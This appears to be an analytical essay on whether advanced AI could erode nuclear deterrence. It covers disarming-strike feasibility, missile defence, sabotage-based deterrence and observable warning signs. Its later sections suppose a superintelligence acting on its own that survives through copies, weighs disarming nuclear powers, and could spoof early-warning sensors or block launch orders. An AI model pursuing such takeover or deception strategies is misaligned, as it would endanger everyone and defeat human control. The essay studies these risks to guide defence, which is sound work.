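His longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, concludes that a strike would be most feasible as a surprise attack in peacetime. Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and most of their submarines in port. The attacker would have to find only the few submarines at sea and hit everything else before leaders could respond. Pimpale estimates that missiles fired from nearby submarines could arrive in under 10 minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a launch.

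Missile defence would then have to stop any missiles that survived. The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of success, and Pimpale imagines about 100,000 more in space. Even a defence with a 90% chance of stopping each missile would leave a serious risk. If five missiles survived, the chance that at least one got through would be about 41%.

Pimpale shows that AI could threaten deterrence without being godlike, because a disarming strike wouldn't require any miraculous invention. His plan would still need several enormous projects to work together the first time. He estimates that it would take two to five years after a country gained a sufficient lead. A superintelligence might do it faster than the AI he has in mind, but his study is not evidence that anyone could disarm a nuclear power within weeks.

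### Deterrence as a way to buy time

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, falls between these positions. It argues that nuclear weapons will mostly give their owners time, which helps only countries that can use it to improve their own AI and forces.

The essay gives reasons to doubt that every weapon could be found and destroyed, or that missile defence alone would be enough. Interceptors in orbit circle the Earth, so only a few are in the right place when a missile takes off. By the essay's figures, the United States would need more than 1,600 to reliably stop one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. If the number needed grew in proportion, Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60 such missiles launched together from one place. That might be enough to stop the missiles that survived a very good first strike, but not a full Russian attack.

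A country could also avoid provoking a nuclear response by making a series of small demands, none of them worth a nuclear war. Meanwhile, it could outgrow its rival economically and use AI to persuade the rival's leaders that resistance was hopeless. This would be dangerous because nobody knows which demand would provoke a nuclear response.

The essay's conclusion depends on the country. The United States probably couldn't use a lead in AI to disarm China, which has its own AI industry and could keep improving its defences. Russia has a large and varied arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so it might eventually become too weak to matter much, as the Soviet Union did before it collapsed. The smaller nuclear powers would be easier to disarm and to pressure.

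The judgement about Russia is less secure than the one about China. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, yet they can't make it do much against its will. A poor country with working nuclear weapons can resist pressure for a long time on the issues it cares about most.

### Whether defenders would have time to adapt

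Takeoff speed matters because almost every reason for confidence in deterrence depends on the defender responding. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage with how fast threatened countries can adapt. If the advantage comes first, those countries are vulnerable until they adapt.

Suppose an AI suddenly becomes able to find mobile launchers, and its government needs six months to check the results and plan a strike. The rival notices after three months and takes a year to build enough decoys. The rival is then vulnerable from month six to month fifteen. If it already had the decoys in storage and could put them out in a month, they would be in place by month four, two months before the strike was ready.

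The rival could notice an advance that required launching thousands of satellites or sending ships to lay sensors across an ocean, and such projects would probably take years. But a government could also use AI to get much more out of intelligence it already collects, and nobody outside would see anything change.

A very fast takeoff would therefore threaten mobile launchers and command links first. Submarines should stay safe for longer, because finding them probably requires new sensors in the water or in orbit. Countries with few or no submarines on patrol would be most at risk in the first few months.

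However, governments act more slowly than their best software, and Winter-Levy expects testing, military planning and political approval to slow down an attacker too. An AI acting for itself wouldn't need a president's approval, but it would still have to check that its plan worked.

### What threatened countries might do

Countries that feared losing their nuclear deterrent could protect it in ways that made an accidental war more likely. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, suggest that these countries might let more people order a launch, in case an AI helped assassinate the leader, or build dead-hand systems that fire unless someone keeps sending a coded message.

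North Korea said in 2022 that an attack endangering its nuclear command would trigger a strike "automatically and immediately", according to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. A threat may well be more believable when carrying it out no longer depends on a frightened leader, but then nobody could stop the strike after a false alarm.

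Pimpale expects countries to make some of these changes out of fear, before anyone builds a force that could disarm them. They might build more warheads or plan to launch as soon as their sensors detected an attack. A treaty could prevent this, but he doubts that the leading country would give up an advantage only it had.

A threatened country could instead sabotage the AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one country made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as bombing data centres. Knowing this, no country would make the attempt.

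Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI superpowers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they want governments to say clearly what would provoke each response, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what goes on inside them. The threat would cover both kinds of attacker, since a country that lost control of its AI would also endanger everyone else.

The main objection is that rivals may not know when to act. Arnold (2025) argues this in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that the plan's red lines are unclear and its threats may not be believable. In 1949 American aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, but some senior officials still doubted the result. The Modern War Institute essay points out that the first superintelligence is unlikely to leave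 any such trace.

The objection is serious. Even METR, with Anthropic's cooperation, couldn't say precisely how much AI had sped up the company's research. A foreign spy agency would have much less information, especially if the progress came from software and needed no new chips. Acting too late might achieve nothing, because the most capable AI would already exist and its owners could have copied it elsewhere.

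Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would let a rival turn an AI lead into permanent dominance, so it is better to make threats of sabotage orderly. They are probably right that governments would consider sabotage. But a government that can't see what its rival is doing might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one, so the threat alone doesn't provide much stability.

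### An AI with no cities to lose

Nuclear deterrence works on governments because they have people and territory to protect. A commenter on the LessWrong essay pointed out that an AI might accept the destruction of 99% of its own side if its enemies lost everything, since it could restore itself from surviving copies and rebuild. The author agreed that an attacker willing to accept such losses would need a much smaller lead.

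A government would also struggle to know where to aim its nuclear weapons. If copies of the AI were running in data centres in thirty countries, the government might have to bomb its allies or its own territory to reach them. Nuclear weapons could destroy the data centres, but the threat to do so might not deter an AI with copies elsewhere.

An AI that struck soon after becoming superintelligent would still depend on people to run power stations, repair equipment and make chips, and a nuclear war could destroy all of that. It would have much less to lose once it had its own robots and factories, which would probably take years.

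If a superintelligence needed to disarm all nine nuclear powers, it would have a harder job than any government. Even with a 95% chance of success against each, its chance of disarming all nine would be about 63% if the outcomes were independent. It would have good reason to work through a government instead, or to wait until nuclear forces relied on AI.

That reliance has begun. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warns that countries are adding AI to nuclear systems before they have the safeguards to manage it. The United States and China have both promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, but the person deciding whether to launch can still rely on an AI to detect incoming missiles. If several countries used closely related models for early warning, one hidden flaw could affect them all.

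### Signs that deterrence is weakening

The clearest evidence that nuclear forces could be disarmed would come from navies hunting their own missile submarines. A search team that didn't know where the submarines were would have to follow all of them for months while the crews used decoys and jamming, since finding one for an afternoon would mean little. If the team succeeded, the navy would keep the result secret, but it might then start moving its country's warheads to other kinds of launcher.

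Large construction projects would be easier to see. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, or about as many underwater drones near another country's submarine bases, would suggest that someone was trying to build what Pimpale describes. Evidence that the interceptors could reliably tell real warheads from unfamiliar decoys would be a stronger sign than their number.

Governments that feel threatened might also reveal it by changing what they do in peacetime. Russia or China might keep mobile launchers out of their garrisons, send more submarines to sea or give junior commanders authority to launch. Any of these could have another cause, but several at once, soon after a jump in AI ability, would be worrying.

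If the threat is an AI acting on its own, the important tests are those of the people and software that warn of an attack. Governments could check whether an AI can get a false warning past every separate sensor and human check, and whether it can block a genuine order. Deterrence would look more secure if cheap decoys kept fooling the best models, and if nuclear forces could still confirm an attack and pass on orders with all their AI switched off.
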